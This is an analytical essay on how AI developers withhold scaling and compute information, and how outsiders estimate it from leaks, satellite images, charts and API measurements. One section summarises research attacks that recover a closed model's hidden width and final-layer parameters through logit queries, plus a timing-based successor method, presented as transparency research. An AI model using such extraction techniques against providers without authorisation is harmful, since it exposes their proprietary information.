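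Sutskever's argument has grown stronger since. Wan and colleagues note that by 2025 several companies had said their models needed safeguards against biological misuse before release. But Sutskever was talking about giving away the models themselves. Someone who knows only GPT-4's training compute can't run the model or remove its safeguards, as someone with its parameters could. The safety case for withholding scaling results therefore has to rest on what those results would help other developers build.

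In a set of slides, Bostrom (2017) observes that openness narrows the gap between the leading developer and the others. He argues that a leader that is well ahead has time to stop for extra safety tests, but if it publishes its methods, the followers catch up and a pause of the same length may lose it the lead. Any precaution that delays a model or limits its performance becomes harder to take without falling behind, and the developer that takes the fewest precautions may win. This argument fits scaling results well, because publishing a more efficient way to train benefits every developer with enough chips, including those that test least.

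The argument depends on the leader using its lead for safety. Kahn reports that OpenAI spent about six months refining GPT-4 after pretraining, partly to make it safer. But a company can also use a lead to start the next model sooner, and outsiders cannot easily tell which it is doing if it keeps its training records secret. Critics told The Verge that secrecy also makes it harder to develop safeguards against threats from models like GPT-4. Boucher drew the opposite conclusion from Sutskever's reasoning, writing that if the technology is going to be that powerful, a for-profit company should not control it. Sutskever himself had named the concentration of power as the main argument for openness.

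Bostrom thought that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could intensify a race, but that openness about safety measures and goals was probably beneficial. He also favoured partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. Confidential access to scaling results fits that description, since an evaluator can use the results to decide what to test without passing them on to the leader's competitors. His 2017 paper is a preliminary analysis and does not measure how far any publication has narrowed a lead.

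The national-security argument for secrecy is about hostile states rather than careless rivals. Neither OpenAI's explanation nor Google's mentions foreign governments, and "bad actors" is as close as either comes. The strongest version of the argument is that a country short of advanced chips gains the most from learning how to get more out of each one. A published scaling fit or data recipe would therefore help that country more than it would help a well-supplied competitor, and nobody can withdraw the information once it is published.

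Keeping information from adversaries is a good reason not to publish detailed training methods. It is a weaker reason to hide a compute total, which shows an adversary how much computing it needs but not how to manage with less. It hardly applies to a confidential report to the developer's own government, which also wants to keep the information from adversaries. The remaining risk is theft, because every extra copy gives spies another target. A company might also reasonably object to sending its methods to a foreign regulator with weaker security than its own.

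### DeepMind's publication rules

Google DeepMind, which had published the Chinchilla results, later tightened its rules on publication. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced stricter vetting, citing seven current and former scientists. Passages reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describe a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers now. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

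A six-month delay is a modest loss for forecasters. It would have moved the Chinchilla paper from March to September 2022. An internal review that stops papers altogether does more damage, and outsiders cannot count the papers it stops. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts the newspaper's report that the rules also made it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in Google's products. That protects the company's reputation but withholds findings that evaluators need.

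Bostrom had predicted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit researchers. Nolan reports figures that fit this prediction from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But staff also blamed low morale, large cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. A quarter of those who left went to Anthropic, the most common destination, which is also secretive about training. Secrecy may have made DeepMind less appealing, but it cannot be the main reason people moved to Anthropic.

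### How GPT-4's figures got out

The main leak came on 10 July 2023, when Patel and Wong published their report for SemiAnalysis, a research firm. They said they had gathered the information from "many sources", but the public part of the article names none of them. The figures were for paying subscribers only, but copies soon appeared on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised the design, and *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a page from the software vendor Klu, gives the hardware and compute. The details below come from these two pages and other copies.

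| Item | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 1.8 trillion |
| Design | Mixture of 16 experts, about 111 billion parameters each, two active at a time |
| Active parameters | About 280 billion |
| Training tokens | About 13 trillion, including repeats |
| Hardware | About 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days |
| Training compute | 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP |

The leaked figures are consistent with each other. Multiplying 6 by 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An A100 can perform up to about 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision normally used for training, so 25,000 of them running for 95 days could do 6.4 × 10^25. The leaked total is 34 per cent of that, which is within the 30 to 50 per cent that Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, gives as typical utilisation for large runs.

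This shows that the figures are plausible but doesn't confirm them, because whoever compiled them could have calculated the compute from the other entries, which would guarantee that they agree.

The service that OpenAI sold provides a better check. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so it has to read all of them from memory each time it generates one. Patel and Wong calculated that even eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips could not run a dense model of a trillion parameters at 33 tokens a second, roughly the speed of a fast reader. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. That supports the claim that only part of a very large model was active at a time, but it does not show the number of experts, the number of training tokens or the compute.

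Other reports support the leak less than they seem to. The Decoder wrote that the leak confirmed most of what the programmer George Hotz and others had already said. But the sources are unnamed, so Hotz and SemiAnalysis may have heard it from the same people. Some copies of the leak also list 15 experts with 120 billion parameters each instead of 16 with 111 billion, though the total is about the same.

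The most interesting later evidence came from Nvidia, which makes the chips. In March 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, referred in a keynote to a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) records that many people took this to be GPT-4. Nvidia was well placed to know GPT-4's size, but it could also have used a figure that was already circulating. Even if Nvidia was confirming the leak, it confirmed only the total parameter count, not the numbers of active parameters and training tokens on which the compute estimate depends.

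The estimate has nevertheless become part of the public record. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" entry, its least certain grade, because it had to estimate the training duration and hardware from secondhand reports. But when Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it counted GPT-4 among those known to exceed that level, and used the lowest score in that group to help decide which other models to examine. GPT-4 would fall below 10^25 FLOP if the leak overstated its compute by a little more than a factor of two. An error of that size could matter a great deal for a model close to a legal threshold, even though it would barely matter on a chart covering many orders of magnitude.

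### PaLM 2 and the limits of leaks

The PaLM 2 leak had a better source. Google announced the model in May 2023 without saying how much data it had used. About a week later, CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) reported that the model had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, based on internal documents CNBC had seen. Google declined to comment.

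The original PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, so the leaked figures fit Google's statement that PaLM 2 was smaller than earlier models. By the 6ND rule, they imply about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM 2, nearly three times as much as for PaLM. The ratio of tokens to parameters rose from 1.4 to 10.6, a large move in the direction the Chinchilla results supported. However, PaLM 2 came in four sizes, and CNBC did not say which one the figures described. Applying them to a smaller version would badly overstate its compute.

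CNBC's two figures for PaLM 2 soon looked better supported than they were. The newsletter issue *PaLM 2 release* (The Memo, 2023) listed both as "confirmed by CNBC", although CNBC was their source and Google had confirmed neither. It also called PaLM 2 about 34 per cent of the size of GPT-4, assuming GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters. With the 1.8 trillion that leaked two months later, the proportion would be 19 per cent. Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* repeated CNBC's token count and said it cast doubt on Google's claim to have used a smaller dataset, but the claim CNBC had reported was about a smaller model. A forecaster who counted the three articles as separate sources would have had only one, CNBC.

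Leaks also tend to arrive too late for oversight. OpenAI spent six months refining GPT-4 before its release, so pretraining had ended by about September 2022, some ten months before the SemiAnalysis report. An evaluator testing the model before release could not have used any of these figures. A developer also loses nothing by declining to comment and leaving a wrong number in circulation, whereas correcting it would mean disclosing the right one.

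The information that leaks depends on who is willing to talk and what readers will pay for. Patel and Wong promised subscribers GPT-4's parameter count, token count, data composition and hardware, but their list of contents includes no scaling fit or training log. Leaks therefore gave outsiders a rough idea of how much compute had gone into GPT-4, but not of how much improvement OpenAI expected from the next tenfold increase in compute. When press reports in late 2024 suggested that gains from larger models were disappointing, outsiders had no recent scaling curve from a closed developer to check the reports against.

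## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and reasoning models: guessing at the returns to scale

From November 2024, outsiders tried to work out whether larger training runs still produced better models. They had press reports, two OpenAI releases and a few charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Some concluded that scaling had ended. Others concluded that it would continue but that another use of compute improved models more for the moment, and the public facts were consistent with both conclusions.

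### The reports of November 2024

The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to run the startup Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on X that "there is no wall", but neither he nor Sutskever provided a loss curve.

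The following month, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, accepted that several companies had trained larger models without releasing them, but thought it was unclear what to conclude from this. The runs might have failed for technical reasons, such as faults in training across several data centres. The models might not have improved on GPT-4 enough to be worth releasing, or the developers might still have been trying to improve them through fine-tuning.

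The developers' records could have helped distinguish between these explanations. A log like the one Meta released for OPT-175B would show a technical failure. A scaling-law fit like the one OpenAI made for GPT-4 would show whether the final loss matched the prediction from smaller models. If it did, and the model still disappointed its developers, then pretraining was working as expected and the problem was turning a lower loss into useful abilities.

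Narayanan and colleagues doubted that insiders knew much more than anyone else. They argued that knowing about unreleased models gives an advantage of a few months at most, which matters little in a three-year forecast. They also pointed out that Sutskever had a commercial motive to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and to play it down once he had to compete with much less capital. Such motives are a good reason to discount what executives say, but a weaker reason to think their companies' records would be no help, since OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss from far smaller models.

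### Two releases and two readings

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a newsletter article from later that year, quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI. He believed that OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, apparently with less training compute. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times more compute than the one before. Had that pattern continued, GPT-5 would have used around 10^27 FLOP.

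Someone who thought scaling had ended could explain this by saying that OpenAI had built a much larger model, found the improvement too small for the price, and gone back to a smaller one.

The other explanation depends on reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. Developers had used very little compute on post-training until then, so they could multiply that amount many times with the compute needed for a small increase in pretraining. OpenAI was also short of chips. By You's estimate, it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. The company needed many of the rest to serve customers and run experiments.

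GPT-4.5 was also a poor test of the old trend. By the estimates below, it used between 6 and 27 times the leaked compute figure for GPT-4, well short of 100 times. Many users also compared it with reasoning models, which benefited from a kind of training that GPT-4.5 lacked.

The disappointment with GPT-5 is also weak evidence of a slowdown. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 greatly exceeded GPT-4 on benchmarks, as GPT-4 had exceeded its predecessor, and attributed the muted reception to the many models released in between. But GPT-5's gains don't show that scaling up pretraining still brings large improvements, because they could have come almost entirely from reinforcement learning.

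Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, didn't settle the argument either. Transformer describes it as pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet not markedly better than smaller competitors. A pessimist could conclude that the larger run didn't help much, while an optimist could blame xAI's algorithms, as some observers did. Deciding between these explanations would require xAI's scaling fit, which would show how much its models improved with compute under its own methods.

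By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had concluded that more compute in initial training was still improving models, in addition to the gains from post-training.

### Estimating the compute of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 comes from Epoch AI, and the evidence for the two models differs in kind. For GPT-4.5 there was a building to look at. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, along with a third-party estimate, to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It put the length of the run at 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. Chip counts and durations convert to training compute through

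C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, the low inputs give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high inputs give 5.7 × 10^26. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecasting post from spring 2025, estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming the same utilisation, 100,000 chips and three and a half months of training.

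Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning added between 10 and 200 per cent of the compute used in pretraining. The total would then be between 1.1 and 3 times the pretraining compute, so this assumption alone can change the estimate by a factor of 2.7. For OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, Epoch AI had assumed only 1 to 30 per cent.

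The size of P is uncertain too. Suppose that OpenAI pretrained GPT-5 at about the same scale as GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, for which Epoch AI gives a range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The two models then compare as follows.

| Model | All inputs low | All inputs high |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The ranges barely overlap. GPT-5 could have used more compute only if nearly every input to its estimate was at the top of its range and nearly every input to GPT-4.5's was at the bottom. So Epoch AI's claim that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more is fair if GPT-5's pretraining was on GPT-4o's scale.

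That condition is the weakest part of the estimate. Outsiders can roughly infer a model's size from its price and speed, but not how many tokens it was trained on. By the 6ND rule, a model with 250 billion active parameters would reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP if it trained on about 130 trillion tokens. That is a lot of text, but not an impossible amount. *Slowdown After 2028* notes that the developers of two open models, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, disclosed datasets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens, and that earlier research found little harm in repeating data up to about five times. A small model can therefore have used a lot of training compute, and only OpenAI knows whether GPT-5 did.

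### Why OpenAI might have chosen the smaller run

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the drop by comparing pretraining with post-training. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. New reasoning methods then let them cut pretraining about tenfold and still get the same performance. Epoch AI supposes, for example, that OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new methods, OpenAI could have produced an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold reduction is a rough figure based on limited data and that it varies by benchmark.

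This explains why OpenAI could spend less, but not why it didn't apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 to get an even better model. Epoch AI's answer is that OpenAI ran short of time. Reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks, and a larger model takes longer on each attempt. The methods also needed many trial runs and suitable problems, which take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

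The account is plausible, but it is inferred from the outcome of a private decision, and a company that had lost faith in pretraining would have made the same choice. Epoch AI also counts only the final training run. It thinks the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since reports put OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The smaller final run was therefore not a sign that OpenAI was cutting back on compute.

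### The prediction about GPT-6

The same article predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Multiplying post-training compute adds little to total training compute only while post-training is small. If it starts at 1 per cent of pretraining, the first tenfold increase raises the total by 9 per cent and the second by about 80 per cent. Post-training then equals pretraining, and a third tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. At that rate, further scaling would require a much larger budget within a year.

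Epoch AI acknowledged that good data or suitable training tasks might run out first. It also pointed out that there is no agreed rule for which compute to count toward a model's total. If a large model generates synthetic text to train a smaller one, the smaller model's total could reasonably include the compute that went into the larger one.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company told reporters that the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the chips were Grace Blackwell systems. Each Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 10^20 a second. At that rate,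 they would pass the low estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute in two weeks and the high estimate in 66 days.

Epoch AI was therefore almost certainly right, unless OpenAI meant only that the run used the most chips, and the run was also unusually short. But nobody outside the company appears to have published a compute total that would settle the question. The ten items on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page published between 4 November and 3 December 2026 included no estimate for any GPT-6 model.

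The missing number matters for other forecasts. Two months of training on those chips would use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and four months about 10^27. In 2025, You predicted that no company would carry out a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Whether GPT-6 Astra contradicts his prediction depends on how long the run lasted and how OpenAI divided it between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

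Rumours help even less here than they did with GPT-4. 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, repeated a claim from X that GPT-6 had 10 trillion parameters. Training compute can't be estimated from that figure without the number of active parameters and training tokens. The article also states that OpenAI had completed no full-scale pretraining of a next-generation model since GPT-4o came out in May 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the large GPT-4.5 run that Epoch AI dates to the summer of 2024.

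OpenAI provided better evidence in November 2026, when it published the loss of its base models (models that have been pretrained but not post-trained) on computer code kept out of their training data. The chart covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one internal model, and is strong evidence against the view that pretraining had stopped improving models. Raschka (2026) reproduces it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* and welcomes it as rare openness from a closed developer.

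However, the horizontal axis of that chart shows dates, and Raschka would still like it to show training FLOP. Loss can fall from one year to the next because a developer used more compute, found better algorithms or changed its data. Raschka's example of unglamorous work that may still bring gains is deciding how much code to put in the training mix. More code would lower the loss on a test made of code even if compute stayed the same. So two years after the reports of a slowdown, outsiders learned that OpenAI's base models had kept improving, but not how much a tenfold increase in compute had improved them.

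### Charts without units

OpenAI's public evidence on scaling reinforcement learning started with the launch of o1. The company showed two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute the model used while answering. Both compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers.

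A reader can recover the slope from this plot but not the amount of compute, as with OpenAI's plot of GPT-4's loss. The slope is the gain in percentage points from each tenfold increase in compute, and measuring it only requires knowing how many factors of ten the axis covers.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, used the two o1 charts in October 2025 to argue that reinforcement learning scales badly. He read both as covering a hundredfold range of compute, over which longer thinking raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent and more training raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The slope for training was roughly half the slope for thinking, so Ord concluded that going from 20 to 80 per cent by training alone would take 10,000 times more compute. A later chart, from the launch of OpenAI's o3, fitted his estimate, showing accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over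 a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compared this with pretraining. Two earlier estimates equated a hundredfold increase in training compute with a thousandfold increase in the compute used for answering. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as longer thinking does for the same gain, he estimated that it would take a millionfold increase to match one full generation of GPT. Developers' early gains had cost them little because they started with so little reinforcement learning. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and at that point another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole run cost 5.5 times as much. Ord therefore expected slower progress from compute, with more of it coming from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses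 them.

The general point about costs is sound, and Epoch AI reached it separately. The large numbers are much less certain, because the slopes enter the calculation as an exponent and a small error in reading them becomes a large error in the result. On the o1 charts, each tenfold increase in compute raised the score by 30 points when used for thinking and 16.5 points when used for training, a ratio of 1.8. Using 1.8 instead of 2 reduces the 10,000-fold increase to about 4,000-fold and the millionfold increase to a little under 300,000-fold.

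The o3 chart is weaker support than it looks, because part of the improvement may have come from better pretraining. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that o1 and o3 very likely started from different base models. Ord noted that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on two benchmarks, which would fit his rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. OpenAI hasn't published how much GPT-5 had, so the comparison can't confirm the rule.

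Other critics rejected Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled, arguing that companies were still building the data centres for much larger runs. OpenAI's loss chart has since supported them. The slowdown Ord expected hasn't arrived either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page gives a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. But OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so the score doesn't show whether Ord was wrong about the returns to reinforcement learning or only about how much the other methods would contribute.

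### A public curve for reinforcement learning

In spring 2025, *Slowdown After 2028* found no public evidence that reinforcement learning kept helping beyond a modest amount. It described an experiment in which models with this training solved more problems than their base model when given only a few attempts at each, but the base model overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. This suggested that reinforcement learning was mostly making existing abilities more reliable, in which case pretraining would limit what it could achieve. The post added that a paper on scaling laws could resolve the question.

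Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, supplied the first large public study that October. The work took place largely at Meta and used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that a program could mark automatically. The team kept back 1,000 problems and, every 100 training steps, had the model attempt each of them 16 times. They fitted the average pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

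R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C hours of chip time, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute needed to achieve half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When B is 2, doubling compute from M takes the model from 50 to 80 per cent of the possible gain, and doubling it again takes it to 94 per cent, which leaves only about 6 per cent to gain from any further compute.

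To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. They did the same with a larger mixture-of-experts model, fitting 16,000 hours and predicting up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. Reinforcement learning can therefore be predictable, but these forecasts extended to only two or three times the hours used for fitting. OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's coding results over a thousandfold increase in compute.

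The ceiling depended on the recipe. The team's combination of methods, ScaleRL, levelled off at a pass rate of 0.61, a higher ceiling than those of the recipes they copied from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. Some methods that led at low compute fell behind at high compute, so a forecaster who saw only the early results could have ranked them in the wrong order.

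In the formula above, going from 20 to 80 per cent of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. ScaleRL had a B of about 2, so it needed about 4 times as much. Ord's factor of 10,000 would require a B of about 0.3. The two results aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI plotted accuracy on a competition and Khatri's team measured progress towards a ceiling on problems like those in training. But the gap is far too wide to treat the slope of one company's chart as a general property of reinforcement learning.

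The study doesn't show that Ord was too pessimistic, either. ScaleRL's curve rises fast and then levels off at 0.61, so continuing the same run wouldn't raise it much further. Letting the model write longer answers, using larger batches of problems, or starting from a larger model did raise the ceiling. The mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The returns to reinforcement learning therefore depend on the pretraining before it, and the team left a law covering both for future work. They also measured success mainly on problems similar to the training set. Scores on separate tests tended to rise too, but the study doesn't give a formula for predicting them.

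Khatri and colleagues report a figure that is a useful check on the GPT-5 estimate. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute, which is below the range Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and o3, which makes a much higher share for GPT-5 believable but also shows how quickly a published ratio goes out of date.

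Some researchers have continued this work in public. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines how to scale sampling compute, the compute used to generate trial answers during reinforcement learning. Some of its experiments ran on a cluster at Carnegie Mellon University. The leading companies' own scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

The public experiments are far smaller than the companies' runs. On Epoch AI's low estimate, training GPT-4.5 took about 86 million H100-hours. The longest run in Khatri's study took 100,000 hours on chips about two and a half times as fast, so it used roughly 1/350 as much compute. If OpenAI used even a tenth as much compute on reinforcement learning for a later model as it had on pretraining GPT-4.5, an outsider would have to extend the study's curve to about 35 times the compute of its longest run. The study tested such extensions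 over less than a threefold increase.

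## Measuring closed models from the outside

Outsiders who have none of a developer's records can still pay to use its closed models through an API, an interface that lets their programs submit prompts and receive answers. Since 2024, researchers have used the answers, their timing and their price to estimate how large the models are. They measured one internal dimension of some older OpenAI models exactly, but their estimates of one recent model's size differ by more than a factor of six.

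### The rank of the output scores

In its last step, a language model turns a list of d numbers into one score for each token in its vocabulary. The length of that list, d, is the model's hidden dimension, or width. It is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens. The calculation is

z = Wh

where h is the list of d numbers, W is a fixed table with one row per token and d columns, and z contains the scores. A further step converts the scores to probabilities.

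Every possible z is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns. If d were 2 and the vocabulary had only three tokens, all the score lists would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and any two that weren't multiples of each other would be enough to construct the rest. In larger models, it takes d lists to construct the rest. If an outsider collects score lists for many prompts and puts them side by side in a matrix, the rank of the matrix, which is the smallest number of lists from which all the others can be built, rises with each new list until it reaches d and then stays there.

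*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) presented this idea at about the same time. Rounding in the model's arithmetic makes the rank slightly imprecise, so both teams looked for the point where additional lists add only noise. Carlini and colleagues found that point at 2,047 on an open model with a width of 2,048. Commercial APIs did not return whole score lists, but they showed the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, which was enough to reconstruct the lists.

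Carlini's team found that two old OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The measurements cost one and two dollars, and OpenAI confirmed both widths. The team also recovered the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request. Finlayson and colleagues measured that model's width at between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make a model look wider. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably had about 7 billion active parameters, though its total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model.

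OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make a model's width harder to measure. The same technique also copies the model's final layer of parameters, which gave them a reason to restrict it besides hiding the width. Finlayson and colleagues had argued for keeping the access. They wrote that knowing the width does not help a competitor improve its own model, and that customers could use the score lists to detect whether a provider had quietly changed the model it was selling. A developer can also falsify the measurement by adding artificial dimensions to a finished model. Carlini's team demonstrated this by making a model with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024.

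### NightVision

By 2026, most commercial APIs revealed only the probability of the token the model had produced, and no longer let customers adjust the scores. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that a model's width could still be inferred through such an API. Their method, NightVision, collects many answers to each of a large set of prompts and keeps the tokens that appear for nearly every prompt. The probabilities of those tokens form a smaller matrix, whose rank again indicates the width.

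NightVision then uses time. When a prompt is very long, most of the delay before the first token of the answer comes from processing the prompt, and it follows roughly

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

where T is the delay, L the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt, and α and β constants fitted on open models. With T measured and d estimated, L is the only unknown. For a model with the proportions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, the parameter count is then approximately

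N ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, which gives 1.0 billion plus 7.0 billion, or 8 billion parameters.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. Its width estimates were off by 23 per cent on average, with four exactly right and twelve within 10 per cent. For models above 3 billion parameters, the average error on the parameter count was about 53 per cent when they supplied an accurate width and about 65 per cent when they used NightVision's own estimate.

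Most of the error in the parameter count seems to come from the timing. The delay fixes the product of the depth L and the width d, so a width that is 23 per cent too high makes the depth about 19 per cent too low. The main term of the count, 13 × Ld × d, is then only 23 per cent too high.

An error of 53 per cent would be good enough for many forecasts if it held for the largest closed models, but nobody has shown that it does. The biggest model in the test had 30 billion parameters. The timing formula has to be calibrated to the hardware and software that serve the model, and the open Qwen 3.5 models needed a different β. The team has not tried the timing method on mixture-of-experts models as companies deploy them.

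NightVision is also expensive. It typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 method needed for similar accuracy. At a dollar per million tokens, that would cost $400,000. The companies' restrictions have therefore made this kind of measurement too expensive for most outsiders, though it is still possible.

### Counting obscure facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) instead measured how much a model knows. A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but to know the year a small museum opened, it must have stored that year in its parameters. Earlier experiments suggest that a model stores between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits, so each such date fills roughly two to five parameters.

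Ordinary exams are a poor measure of a model's size because training methods keep improving. Li found that open models of a given size gained about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. On his own questions, scores at a given size hardly changed over nearly three years of releases. That result also held up when others checked it, and it is the best reason to take the method seriously.

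The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, from the capital of Norway to the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill. In the first version, from April 2026, Li fitted the scores of 89 open models with

A = 0.147 × log₁₀ N + 0.132

where A is the score, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of parameters in billions. Solving for N gives

N = 10^((A − 0.132)/0.147)

In the formula, a score of 0.718 corresponds to 9.7 trillion parameters, the figure that spread on social media as the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each extra percentage point raises the estimate by 17 per cent, so ten points multiply it by 4.8. The GPT-5.5 estimate is also an extrapolation, to six times the size of the largest open model in the fit, which had 1.6 trillion parameters.

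Two researchers, Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan, reran the published code and found two problems.

The larger problem was in the scoring. A correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. The paper said a model's score on a level could be negative, but the code replaced every negative score with zero. Suppose a small model gets 10 of the 200 questions on a hard level right and 100 wrong, and a large model gets 120 right and 40 wrong. Their average scores per question are −0.45 and 0.40, a gap of 0.85. Replacing the negative score with zero shrinks the gap to 0.40. Small models guess wrongly more often, so this raised their scores most and flattened the fitted line. On a flatter line, the same lead in score implies a much larger model. After the corrections, ten extra points multiplied the estimated size by 2.3 instead of 4.8.

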